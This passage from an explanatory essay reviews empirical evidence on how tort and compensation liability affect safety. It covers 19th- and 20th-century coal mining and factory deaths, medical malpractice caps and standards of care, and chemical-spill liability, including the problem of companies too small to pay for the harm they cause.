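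Veljanovski's *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th-Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities* (2021) examined British mines from 1873 to 1914. Parliament increased employers' liability in 1880 and, from 1897, required employers to compensate injured miners. Veljanovski found little evidence that either law changed the death rate, and some evidence that wages had adjusted instead, as Chelius's theory predicts.

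| Researcher | Industry and period | Deaths or accidents after employers' liability laws | Deaths after workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelius | Machinery, 26 US states, 1900–1940 | Fell | Fell |
| Buffum | US interstate railroads, law of 1906 | Fell | Not covered |
| Fishback | Coal, 23 US states, 1903–1930 | Rose 20% | Rose 28% |
| Buffum | Coal, a slightly different US sample | Rose 25% | Rose 19% |
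| Veljanovski | Coal, Britain, 1873–1914 | Little change | Little change |

Within each industry, laws that abolished the fault requirement and laws that only weakened employers' defenses moved deaths in the same direction. Coal deaths rose by a similar amount under both, and Buffum and Fishback disagree about which had the larger effect. These studies are therefore better evidence about the effect of increasing what employers pay for accidents than about the choice between negligence and strict liability.

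### Guards in the factory and props in the mine

The same reform reduced deaths among machine operators and increased them among miners. Fishback and Kantor explain the difference by how employers and workers each respond to higher compensation. Employers have more reason to prevent accidents because each one costs them more. Workers have less reason to, because they lose less income if they are hurt, which is a form of moral hazard. The accident rate depends on whose behavior changes more, and that depends on what each side can do with little money or effort.

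Manufacturers found that they could eliminate many accidents by putting safety guards near blades and gears. The guards protected even careless workers, and nobody had to remember to use them. Factory workers were also easy to supervise, since a foreman could probably speak to sixty of them in two hours and could watch the whole floor from a catwalk. Railroads could also make their equipment safer.

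Mines were different. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* describes how American miners worked in separate rooms, with pillars of coal and timber props holding up the roof. Most were paid by the ton, and setting new props took time away from loading coal. Miners were therefore tempted to finish loading a car first, and too often the roof fell on them before they set the props.

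Under negligence, that miner would probably have received little or nothing, because his employer could blame the miner's own carelessness. He therefore had a financial reason to stop and set the props. Workers' compensation paid him even if he had been careless, so he could work faster, earn more and still have some income if the roof came down.

Compensation could affect fatal risks even though a miner who died could not collect it. Only one mining accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal, so a miner who put off setting roof props was mostly risking bruises and broken bones, though a few of the resulting roof falls killed miners.

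Mine owners responded to the higher cost of accidents by setting up first-aid teams and training their workers in safety, partly because insurers rewarded safer mines with lower premiums. But they couldn't cheaply watch the roof of every room, because conditions changed constantly and a foreman might have to walk long distances through the mine to see sixty men in a day.

An example with invented costs shows why a mine owner might pay for accidents rather than prevent them. Take a mine with 690 men, where workers' compensation adds one death a year on Fishback's estimate, along with perhaps 75 injuries. If the death costs the mine $2,000 and each injury costs $60, the extra claims come to $6,500. Visiting every man once a day would take about twelve more foremen, who would cost $12,000 a year at $1,000 each, and one visit a day might still not be enough. The owner does better by paying the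 claims. The miners could have prevented the same accidents by spending a few minutes on props, but after the reform they had less reason to.

This problem with strict liability doesn't arise in the basic model, because victims in that model can't protect themselves. Liability makes people safer when the party that has to pay can easily prevent the harm, but shifting the cost away from a victim who could easily prevent it may make people less safe.

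Fishback and Kantor argue that the reform did not leave miners worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher earnings and had better insurance if they were hurt. That is plausible if the miners judged the danger correctly, but less so if they underestimated it. Their families also bore much of the loss without having made the choice.

The account fits the facts well, but Fishback and Kantor offered it after seeing the results and describe it as speculation. A direct test would separate mining deaths by cause. If the account is right, fatal roof falls in the miners' rooms should have become more common, and fatal accidents that the owner could prevent, such as those caused by poor ventilation, less common.

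### Did more miners die, or did more deaths get reported?

Perhaps mines had always been that dangerous and the new laws only improved the records. Workers' compensation certainly gave workers a new reason to report injuries. Before it, a worker who reported an injury might get nothing and be seen as a troublemaker, and an employer who reported one might attract an inspector.

Fishback and Kantor collected the figures in the *Appendixes* to their book (2000). In Ohio, reports of serious nonfatal injuries rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912, partly because the state had tightened its reporting rules before workers' compensation began. Reported deaths rose from 163 to 195. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia, serious injuries rose from 29 to 61 per million tons of coal, while the death rate stayed about the same. Illinois coal mines averaged 492 nonfatal injuries a year around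 the turn of the century and recorded 7,652 in 1919. Deaths rose only from 119 to 145, although the mines had many more workers by then.

Comparisons of nonfatal injuries before and after the reform are therefore worthless. Fishback and Kantor conclude that the reporting of deaths, by contrast, did not jump. They are right that there was nothing like a tenfold increase, but reported deaths did rise 20 percent, from 163 to 195, which is about as large as the effect Fishback found in coal. Some of that rise could be due to chance or a growing workforce, and some to better reporting.

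When Buffum replaced the death certificates with the industrial deaths that states reported, workers' compensation appeared to increase deaths instead of reducing them, which is another reason for caution. Fishback and Kantor attribute much of that increase to reporting, since each state had its own rules and may have changed them over time. They consider the coal figures more reliable because federal agencies collected them specifically for mines, along with the hours and days that miners worked. That is a good reason to trust the coal figures more, but Fishback and Kantor admit they can't completely rule out that reporting explains the rise in those figures.

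Another complication is that safety regulation was changing in the same years. In *The Irony of Reform* (2006), Fishback found that large coal companies worked to narrow the regulations and weaken their enforcement. States with large factories tended to regulate manufacturing earlier, but often enforced the rules poorly. Both Chelius and Fishback accounted for the regulations, but state enforcement is hard to measure. Differences in regulation and enforcement may explain part of the contrast between factories and mines.

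The law professor Alison Morantz considers it an open question whether the original switch made workplaces safer. That seems right for the country as a whole. There is better evidence that the effect differed between industries, since Buffum and Fishback both found an increase in coal deaths, while neither Chelius nor Buffum found an increase in machinery deaths recorded on death certificates.

### What happens when benefits change today

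Later researchers have had better data on deaths, but by then almost every employer was in the workers' compensation system. They mostly compare more and less generous versions of that system, so their results are evidence about how the amount employers pay affects safety, not about the effect of requiring fault.

Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation, so any tendency of workers to take more risks was smaller than the effect on employers. However, they extrapolated from the effects of different benefit levels to a country with no benefits, which nobody has observed. The difference might be smaller if injured workers could sue for negligence instead.

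Nonfatal injuries usually move the other way. Chelius used 1967 data on 2,627 manufacturing plants and found more injuries in states with higher benefits. He thought extra reporting was an unlikely cause because the injury figures came from a survey separate from the claims system. *Workers' Compensation and the Distribution of Occupational Injuries*, which follows 2,798 plants over time, found that higher benefits went with more nonfatal injuries of most kinds but fewer deaths in the same factories.

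Both patterns can be real. A death costs an employer far more than a sprain, so employers concentrate on preventing deaths. Workers are also least likely to become careless around machines that could kill them, and deaths are much harder to fake for benefits than minor injuries. A researcher who looked only at total injuries could conclude that strict liability had not made work safer, even though it was saving lives.

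Gentry and Viscusi (2019), in *Asymmetric Effects on Fatality Rates of Changes in Workers' Compensation Laws*, tested whether reducing employers' liability reverses the safety gains from increasing it. They used confidential records of fatal injuries and studied changes in what workers must prove, how long benefits last and what medical care workers can get, as well as the size of the weekly payment. Death rates fell significantly when states made their laws more generous, but did not rise significantly when states made them less generous.

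Their explanation is that safety spending is often irreversible, as in the earlier example of the hospital that keeps its monitors after damages are capped. The finding supports the suspicion that studies of reduced liability understate the effect new liability can have. It doesn't prove that reducing liability is harmless, because organizations may keep their existing safety equipment but not replace it when it wears out.

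### Going back to negligence in Texas

Texas lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation. Those that do can be sued for negligence, and state law denies them all three of the old defenses (Jinks, Kniesner and colleagues, *Opting out of Workers' Compensation*, 2019). Most large companies that opt out set up their own injury plans, which pay regardless of fault but on the company's terms.

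Morantz (2016), in *Rejecting the Grand Bargain*, studied fifteen large companies that had left the no-fault workers' compensation system in Texas but still belonged to it in other states. Comparing sites within the same company prevents existing differences in safety between companies from skewing the results. Claims for severe traumatic injuries, which are among the hardest to hide or invent, were about 47 percent less common under negligence liability in Texas. If that reflects a real difference in safety, negligence liability worked much better than the no-fault system.

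Morantz warns that the companies may instead have screened claims more aggressively. Many of their plans required workers to report an injury within a day or by the end of the shift, and limited which doctors they could see. Jinks and colleagues, who studied 25 companies that left between 2004 and 2016, found that claim denials rose, which makes this explanation more plausible. The threat of a lawsuit was also weaker than the law suggests. Stanford News (2016) reports that thirteen of Morantz's fifteen companies required employees to take disputes to arbitration, which reduced the risk of a large jury award, and that the companies' legal costs fell.

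Death rates would be a better test. In a 1996 study, the economist Richard Butler found no difference in death rates between Texas companies inside the system and those outside it. But he compared different companies, and Morantz points out that some companies may have left the system because they were already safer.

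## Do hospitals and doctors make fewer errors when they face more malpractice liability?

American states let injured workers collect compensation without proving negligence, but with few exceptions, a patient harmed by careless treatment must still prove it. Most changes in malpractice law since the 1970s have altered only how easily patients can sue and how much they can collect. Researchers have used those changes to compare care under more and less liability, and most of these comparisons show no clear effect on safety. But preventable injuries rose in five states that capped damages, and care seems to have improved where the law raised the standard of care for doctors.

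### How often negligence leads to a payment

Only around 2 percent of patients injured by negligence ever sue, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom (2015), writing for the legal scholarship review site Jotwell. She added that one in six valid claims brings no payment. So if hospitals negligently injure 1,000 patients, about 20 will sue and about 17 will receive money.

That makes the chance of having to pay about 1 in 60. In the earlier example, basic care was worth its cost to the chemical plant's owner only if that chance was more than 1 in 6, even under the version of negligence that deters most. To make up for the missing claims, courts would have to award about sixty times the harm. Many states have instead capped part of the award.

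Doctors also face many lawsuits that have little to do with negligence. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites figures showing that 31 percent of American physicians have been sued during their careers, and that more than 70 percent of those suits led to no payment. A suit that brings no payment isn't necessarily baseless. Still, a doctor who sees careful colleagues sued and careless ones left alone will conclude that care offers little protection, much like the plant owner who faced the erratic court. Insurance covers most of the money, so a lawsuit harms doctors mainly by taking up their time, causing them stress and damaging their reputations.

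Safety and lawsuits are weakly linked. *Liability and the Health Care Bill*, a commentary published by the *California Law Review*, describes a RAND study of California counties. On average, a county with 10 fewer adverse events in a year also had 3.7 fewer malpractice claims. Official counts of adverse events probably miss most injuries, so this doesn't mean that 37 percent of injured patients sue. The study suggests that a hospital that becomes safer can expect fewer claims, even though the legal outcome for any one injured patient is close to random.

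### What 37 studies found

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), the largest review of the evidence, covers 37 American studies from 1990 to late 2019 that met its criteria. Each compared the quality of care under higher and lower malpractice risk. Researchers measured risk by the price of doctors' insurance, how often patients won payments, the size of those payments, a doctor's own history of claims, or state laws that limited lawsuits. Their measures of quality included deaths, hospital readmissions, birth injuries, surgical complications, cancer screening and patient satisfaction.

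The studies were too different to combine into a single estimate, so Mello and colleagues counted how many linked higher liability to better care.

| What researchers measured | Studies | No sign of deterrence | Some sign of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, other than in childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

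Some studies appear in more than one row. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form," was not associated with better care. They thought the evidence was strong enough to draw this conclusion about hospital care, but not about care elsewhere, which few researchers had studied.

The last column overstates the support for deterrence. One of the seven childbirth studies in it, by Dhankhar and Khan, included 56 statistical tests, of which two supported deterrence and one pointed the other way. With that many tests, chance alone would produce one or two results in favor of deterrence. Another study reported that when malpractice awards per resident doubled, deaths from all causes in a county fell by 2 percent. Mello and colleagues call that drop surprisingly large, since medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

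Most of these studies measured the legal risk to doctors, so they contain little direct evidence about organizations. The most direct evidence comes from two studies of nursing homes. In one, homes that had recently paid claims did no better than others on nine measures of quality. In the other, homes in places with more frequent claims had slightly more of their nursing done by registered nurses, but were no better on two other measures.

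Part of the explanation may be that some medical errors aren't choices. A nurse who misreads a label hasn't decided to take less care, so the threat of liability may not change what the nurse does. But a hospital can redesign the label or require a second person to check it. Mello and colleagues favor shifting liability from doctors to hospitals, known as enterprise liability, because hospitals can change how everyone works and claims against a hospital are more likely to affect what it pays for insurance.

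### Could the null results be hiding an effect?

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial by Sage and Underhill published alongside the review, called the review's answer convincing but raised two problems with the underlying studies. One is that the review pooled studies of very different things. Some of the legal reforms were subtle, and doctors tend to know little about the law in their own state. If doctors don't know the rules have changed, a study of the change will find no effect, even if they would respond strongly to a threat they knew about. Including many such studies may have biased the overall result towards zero.

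The other problem is reverse causation. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which go up when care is bad. Suppose lawsuits cut injuries from 220 to 200 a year at a careless hospital and from 100 to 95 at a careful one. The careless hospital still has about twice as many injuries, so it will probably have about twice as many claims. A researcher who compares the two will find more injuries where there is more liability, even though liability made both hospitals safer.

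Studies of legal reforms mostly avoid this problem, but they account for nine of the 15 studies that found no effect on deaths.

Deaths are also a worse measure of care in hospitals than in factories, because most people who die in a hospital die of the illness or injury that brought them there. If negligence caused one hospital death in twenty and a new law prevented a tenth of those, total deaths would fall by half of one percent, which would almost certainly be too small for a study of state laws to detect. The null results on deaths are therefore weak evidence about errors. Those on complications and birth injuries are more informative, because these outcomes depend more directly on the quality of care.

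In *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, Needleman (2022) argues for raising the state's cap and says that in all but one of the studies of legal reform, the estimates were consistent with weaker liability leading to worse care, even where they were not statistically significant. This appears to be wrong. Mello and colleagues list one study that found that accidental deaths fell after states capped damages for pain and suffering, and another that found fewer preventable birth complications after states limited how much each defendant could be made to pay.

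He is on firmer ground when he says that the best single study of caps found an effect.

### Five states that capped damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than lost wages or medical bills. These damages make up more than half of a typical malpractice award. Four of the states set the cap between $250,000 and $500,000, and Florida set it higher.

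Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 to compare these states with 26 that made no such change. They counted patient safety indicators, which are events that good care can usually prevent, such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient or a bloodstream infection from a catheter. A federal health agency defined the indicators, and hospitals record them in their billing data. Each event is rare, so Zabinski and Black combined 22 indicators. They reasoned that a hospital that pays less attention to safety should get worse at many things at once.

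According to Needleman's account of a 2020 draft, preventable events rose by about 16 percent in the states with caps, relative to the others. In an earlier draft the figure was 10 to 15 percent. Malpractice payments per physician fell by 31 percent.

The increase was gradual and broad. In comments reported by Relias Media, a trade publisher, the researchers attributed it to a slow relaxation of care or a failure to reinforce standards. Events that often lead to lawsuits, such as objects left in patients, became more common, and so did infections that rarely lead to lawsuits. Neither patient deaths nor injuries to newborns clearly changed, although one kind of injury to mothers rose by 7 percent in the version of the study that Mello and colleagues reviewed. The published article makes more cautious claims than the drafts, and the summary by Zabinski's firm refers only to "certain non-fatal"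 events.

The workplace studies suggested that safety equipment can stay in place after liability is cut, but many hospital precautions have to be repeated every day. Staff must count the sponges after each operation and wash their hands before touching a catheter. If a hospital stops insisting on these precautions, its care will probably get worse slowly, as habits slip and new staff never learn them.

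With only five states, something else that happened in them at about the same time could explain the result. Black and Zabinski tried to account for this with randomization inference. In its simplest form, researchers pretend that a different set of five states passed the law, calculate the "effect" of this imaginary reform, and repeat this for many of the roughly 170,000 ways to choose five states out of 31. If few of the imaginary reforms produce an effect as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method can't rule out a real change in health care that happened to affect the same five states.

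A change in who gets admitted to hospital could also produce a misleading increase. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year, including 100 fairly healthy ones whom doctors admit only because they fear a lawsuit. If 20 of the other 900 suffer a preventable event and none of the 100 do, the rate is 2 percent. After a cap, doctors might send the 100 healthier patients home. The same 20 events among 900 patients would then give a rate of 2.2 percent, an 11 percent increase with no change in the quality of care. Mello and colleagues warn that such shifts can create false evidence of deterrence. Black himself said that doctors might take on riskier procedures after a cap, which would raise the rate in a similar way.

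The size of the effect also calls for caution. A 16 percent rise in preventable events with a 31 percent fall in payments would mean that safety is very sensitive to liability, even though liability reaches only about one negligent injury in sixty. Hospitals may respond more than that figure suggests, since they often bear more of the cost of their claims than doctors do. But some of the 16 percent could reflect a change in patients or procedures.

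Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, appear to contradict this result. They studied a longer period, 1979 to 2005, during which 25 states adopted or dropped such caps, and found no evidence that care got worse. In their 2014 working paper, caps were associated with a 0.8 percent increase in hospital deaths from selected conditions and a 2.2 percent decrease in serious tears during childbirth, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. They could also rule out a drop in cancer screening of more than about 4 percent.

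The two studies conflict less than they seem. Frakes and Jena's margin of error for childbirth injuries ran from a 12 percent fall to a 6 percent rise in their simplest comparison, and from a 16 percent fall to a 15 percent rise once they allowed for each state's trend. The 7 percent increase that Zabinski and Black found for one such injury is just outside the first range and well inside the second. Frakes and Jena also didn't count surgical errors or infections outside childbirth, so caps could have made hospitals less careful with surgical sponges and catheters without changing deaths or screening.

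### Raising the standard instead of the damages

Frakes and Jena also studied a different kind of reform, a change in the standard courts use to judge doctors. Under the traditional locality rule, American courts judged doctors by the customs of other doctors in the same area, so skipping a useful precaution wasn't negligent if every doctor in town skipped it. Most states gradually switched to a national standard, about 14 of them between 1979 and 2005. After the switch, the law demanded more where care had been worse than the national average and less where it had been better.

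| Measure | Change where the law demanded more | Change where the law demanded less |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | Fell 8–9% | Rose 5% |
| Hospital stays that good outpatient care prevents | Fell 22–47% | Fell 1% |
| Serious tears during childbirth | Fell 13–29% | Fell 4% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | Fell 40–42% | Rose 11% |

The ranges show how much the estimates changed when Frakes and Jena accounted for other differences between states. Care improved on every measure where the law required more, and there was little sign that it got worse where the law required less. The increase in deaths in the right-hand column mostly came before the law changed, so the change probably didn't cause it, but the increase in delivery complications is harder to dismiss.

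This reform tests negligence more directly than a cap does. Suppose a precaution costs a doctor $100 in unpaid time and prevents a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 injury, so it is worth $500 to the patient. If no doctor in the area takes it, a doctor who skips it isn't negligent under the locality rule and owes nothing, so a cap that halves damages makes no difference. But if doctors in the rest of the country take the precaution, a national standard makes skipping it negligent, and the expected harm for which the doctor is liable rises from zero to $500.

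Under a standard based on custom, most doctors comply by doing what they already do. A cap on damages reduces the penalty for conduct that most of them avoid anyway. It affects ordinary doctors mainly through uncertainty, because they may take extra care in case a court misjudges the custom. The null results for caps therefore don't show that doctors ignore the law, since the law may have required nothing new of them.

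This account has a problem if doctors are supposed to be responding to money. At a 1-in-60 chance of payment, the $500 in the example falls to about $8, which isn't enough to justify $100 of the doctor's time. Frakes and Jena suggest that the new standard may have worked partly by informing doctors that better practices existed elsewhere. That would also explain why good doctors didn't get worse when the law required less of them, since they had no reason to forget what they knew. Frakes and Jena couldn't separate this effect from fear of lawsuits. If information caused most of the improvement, a professional body might achieve much the same result by publishing the standard and persuading doctors to follow it.

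The improvements are also suspiciously large. A 40 percent drop in delivery complications would be a very good result for a major safety campaign, and this was a change in a legal doctrine that many doctors may never have heard of. States with unusually bad care also tend to move back towards the average without any reform, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Frakes and Jena found no sign that the gap was closing before the laws changed, and a general drift towards the average should have made the better states worse on most measures, which didn't happen. But 14 states, split into two groups, is a small sample. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and in the published article Frakes and Jena say only that quality "may improve" when the law demands more, which seems about right.

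### Tests nobody needs and patients nobody wants

Liability can also change medical care in ways that don't make it safer. Doctors practice defensive medicine when they give or avoid care to lower their risk of being sued rather than to benefit the patient. They may do too much ("positive" defensive medicine), such as ordering a scan for a headache that is almost certainly harmless, or too little ("negative" defensive medicine), such as refusing to perform a risky operation on a patient who needs it. Doctors report both in surveys.

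Researchers look for positive defensive medicine by checking whether doctors provide fewer services when liability falls, and whether patients then do worse. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite research showing that doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after states capped damages, with no detectable increase in hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics prevent. Caps also reduced some heart procedures with no detectable increase in deaths from heart disease. If those findings are right, liability had been leading doctors to provide treatment that did little good.

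A threat too weak to prevent errors could still be strong enough to cause unnecessary treatment, likely because the burden falls on different people. A doctor who spends another ten minutes checking a patient's history gives up their own time. A doctor who orders a scan gives up almost nothing, because the patient's insurer pays for it, and the scan leaves a record that will look good in court, so even an $8 threat is enough to justify ordering it.

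On this account, testing should fall when liability falls, but the evidence is split. Some researchers found fewer X-rays and similar tests after reforms, while others found no change. One study found that caps increased spending on imaging for Medicare patients, and suggested that doctors who worry less about lawsuits may be more comfortable with uncertain treatment choices, some of which cost more.

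Negative defensive medicine is harder to observe because nobody records the operations that surgeons decline to perform. The best evidence concerns where doctors work. Several studies found that caps increased the number of physicians in a state, though others found no effect. In one of the studies that found an increase, it occurred in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in those with a low risk, as expected if liability was the cause. In the basic model, negligence liability doesn't discourage a useful activity, because careful people owe nothing. But doctors who expect lawsuits however careful they are have a reason to do less of the activity, or to do it in another state. Counts of medical errors don't include the harm to patients who then can't find a surgeon.

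The most recent large review is a January 2026 working paper by Courtemanche and Garuccio, who reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages attract physicians and reduce the risk of lawsuits, overall spending and the use of many services, without harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from caps, funded the work, though the paper states that the views are the authors' own.

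Their conclusion about harm is stronger than the studies they list can support. Outside childbirth, two studies of caps found better outcomes, several found no change, and two found worse outcomes. One of the last two is by Zabinski and Black, and the other found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. These mixed results suggest that the effect on patients is unclear, which is weaker than the claim that there is no effect.

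### Patients who cannot sue

Almost all of this research compares higher liability with lower liability. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber were able to compare liability with no liability, because active-duty members of the U.S. military could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, while other patients of the same doctors could.

In a 2019 study, Frakes and Gruber estimated that spending on hospital stays was about 5 percent lower when patients could not sue. Doctors also ordered fewer diagnostic procedures. The patients were not measurably more likely to die within 90 days or a year, to return to the hospital within 30 days, or to suffer one of the preventable events that Zabinski and Black counted. This is some of the best evidence that defensive medicine exists. But removing all liability lowered spending by only about 5 percent, which suggests that fear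 of lawsuits explains a small part of what American hospitals spend.

In a separate study published in 2020, Frakes and Gruber found that cesarean sections, by contrast, became more common when patients couldn't sue. Another study found the same after states capped damages. If obstetricians performed cesareans to protect themselves from lawsuits, as many people assume, cesareans should have become less common. They may have increased because surgery carries legal risks of its own, so liability had been discouraging cesareans that doctors preferred for other reasons. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable effect on the health of mothers or babies.

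Comparing soldiers, who can't sue, with their families, who can, is informative about the decisions doctors make for individual patients, but much less so about the precautions a hospital takes for all its patients at once. A military doctor can decide not to order a scan for one soldier, but the hospital can't run separate infection-control programs for soldiers and their families. As long as some patients can sue, the hospital has a reason to keep the precautions that protect everyone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hospitals would be just as safe if nobody could sue them. A state cap reduces liability for every patient in the hospital, which may be why Zabinski and Black found more preventable injuries and Frakes and Gruber did not.

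## Do industrial operators prevent more spills under liability, even when they could not pay for the harm?

Between 1987 and 1995, American states that held polluters strictly liable for cleanup had more injuries from chemical spills than states that required proof of negligence. Strict liability probably didn't cause the extra injuries, because states with bad spill records were more likely to adopt it. Better evidence comes from two later changes in how much a company could lose. A court ruling shielded some parent companies from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs, and those subsidiaries then did less to control pollution. Texas required oil and gas drillers to show that they could pay for damage, and small drillers then broke fewer rules or left the business.

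### More injuries under strict liability

Superfund, the federal cleanup law of 1980, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters pay to clean up the most dangerous toxic sites, whether or not they were careless. States passed their own versions for the many sites not on the federal list. By 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable under these laws, and by 1995, 40 did. In the other states, the government had to prove that the polluter had been negligent or worse.

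Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used nine years of spill reports to the EPA to compare states with strict liability to states with negligence liability. Many reports left out how much had spilled, so Alberini and Austin measured severity by the number of people hurt in spills at plants, which averaged about 13 per state per year. After adjusting for differences in industry, hazardous waste, population density and politics, they found more than twice as many injuries in the strict liability states.

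Some states may have been more dangerous for lasting reasons, such as older plants. To account for this, Alberini and Austin also compared each state with itself before and after it changed its law. Injuries were still about 40 percent higher under strict liability. This comparison depends mostly on the 14 or so states that adopted strict liability during the study.

If states adopted strict liability because their spills were frequent or rising, both results could appear even if the law worked. Suppose a spill-prone state would have 40 injuries a year under negligence and a safer state would have 10. The spill-prone state adopts strict liability, which halves its injuries to 20. A researcher who compares the two states finds twice as many injuries under strict liability. Comparing the spill-prone state with its own past avoids this error only if the underlying danger was stable. If annual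 injuries were at 15 a few years earlier and heading for 40, the researcher sees a rise from 15 to 20 and blames the new law.

### How the result reversed

To deal with this problem, Alberini and Austin first estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability in a given year, based on the previous year's spills and injuries, residents' education, public spending and other characteristics. States with more spills and injuries were more likely to have it. They then repeated the comparison using this predicted likelihood in place of the actual law. The estimate changed sign, and strict liability was now associated with roughly half as many injuries.

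The two-step method gives the right answer only if the characteristics that predict a state's law have no other connection with injuries, which is hard to believe here. A state with many spills last year will probably have many this year, whatever its law. That would tend to make strict liability look worse than it is, so it doesn't easily explain the reversal. Differences in education might explain it. States where more adults had not finished high school were less likely to adopt strict liability, and if those states also had more dangerous plants, their extra injuries would look like a result of keeping negligence.

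Alberini and Austin's software failed to produce the margins of error that the two-step method requires, so they used a general-purpose substitute that may make the result look more certain than it is. They also looked at the strict liability states alone and found that injuries fell by about 2 percent for each year since adoption. But this check had no comparison group and did not adjust for national trends, so a general improvement in safety could explain the decline.

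Depending on the model, the same data show strict liability doubling injuries, raising them by 40 percent or halving them. The first two estimates are probably misleading, because there is direct evidence that spill-prone states chose strict liability. The third is more plausible, but its size depends on assumptions that nobody can check with these data. The laws were also an indirect way to prevent injuries, since they mostly made polluters pay for cleaning up the site rather than for hurting people.

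### When the harm is larger than the company

A spill can cost more than the company that caused it is worth. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way.

At the chemical plant in the earlier example, basic care costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a $100 million fire from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Suppose the owner has assets of A million dollars, with A less than 100. If the owner takes no care, they expect to lose 3 percent of A each year under either liability rule.

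Under strict liability, basic care reduces that expected loss to 1.5 percent of A. It is worth buying only if

0.015 × A > 0.5, so A must be more than about $33 million.

Under negligence, basic care removes the whole expected loss, because a careful owner isn't liable. It is worth buying if

0.03 × A > 0.5, so A must be more than about $17 million.

| Owner's assets | Yearly cost with no care | Yearly cost with basic care, strict liability | Yearly cost with basic care, negligence | When the owner takes basic care |
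|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.30m | $0.65m | $0.50m | Under neither rule |
| $25m | $0.75m | $0.875m | $0.50m | Only under negligence |
| $50m | $1.50m | $1.25m | $0.50m | Under both rules |

An owner with $25 million behaves just like a rich owner whose victims collect after only one fire in four. If a careless owner pays only for the fires that basic care would have prevented, the threshold under negligence rises to $33 million too.

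Shavell's result assumes that care takes effort rather than money, so it doesn't reduce the assets at stake. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. An owner who buys a sprinkler system and then goes bankrupt after a fire has spent money that the victims would otherwise have taken, so the owner doesn't bear the system's full cost. At this plant, with a 1.5 percent chance of a fire, this saves the owner only $7,500 a year and lowers the strict liability threshold from $33.3 million to $32.8 million. The saving would be larger for a company that was more likely to fail.

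For similar reasons, richer companies may not always be safer. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) describes a model by the economist Randolph Beard in which the size of an accident is uncertain. In this model, bankruptcy lowers both the benefit of care to the company and the real cost of that care, so the company may take too little care or too much.

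Limited assets can also keep a dangerous plant open when strict liability would otherwise close it. In the earlier example, strict liability closed the plant that earned $1.2 million a year. An owner with only $10 million in assets would keep it open and take no care, because the owner's expected liability would be $0.3 million. The neighbors would bear nearly all of the $3.0 million in expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

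### Moving the danger to a smaller company

If small companies can escape liability, a large company has a reason to hand its most dangerous work to one. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins published evidence that this had happened. As Alberini and Austin describe the study, especially many small manufacturers entered industries where workers' exposure to toxic substances could lead to large claims over their long-term health. This is consistent with companies avoiding liability, but it doesn't show that large companies sent work to small ones, or that the small ones did it less safely.

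In the best-known case, Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

The case shows that a fine has little effect on a company without assets, but it doesn't show why Allied chose the contractor. Allied made the arrangement seven years before Superfund, so it can't have been responding to that law. Allied also still faced some liability of its own under the contract, because it was also discharging Kepone illegally into the James River.

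Alberini and Austin looked for signs that large companies were widely moving risky work to small ones. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.2 percent more spill injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In states with negligence liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.7 percent more injuries, while the number of small plants had no clear association. They suggested that strict liability had led large companies to shift risky work to small ones.

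Strict liability may instead have made large companies more careful while leaving judgment-proof ones as careless as before. Small plants would then have accounted for most of the remaining injuries even if strict liability had not shifted any dangerous work to them.

The data can't distinguish between them. Spill reports rarely contained enough information to identify the company responsible, so Alberini and Austin had only state totals. They also had to use a plant's number of employees as a stand-in for the company's wealth, although a plant with 15 workers can belong to a very rich company. They had to drop some of their other variables before the software could produce an estimate. The result is a reason to suspect avoidance, but it is weak evidence of how common avoidance was.

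### When parent companies stopped paying for their subsidiaries

A company can also put dangerous work in a subsidiary, which keeps the work within the same corporate group. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually loses only what it invested. The Conyers neighbors are trying to hold a parent company liable, and a Supreme Court decision about Superfund provides unusually good evidence on whether such liability changes how subsidiaries behave.

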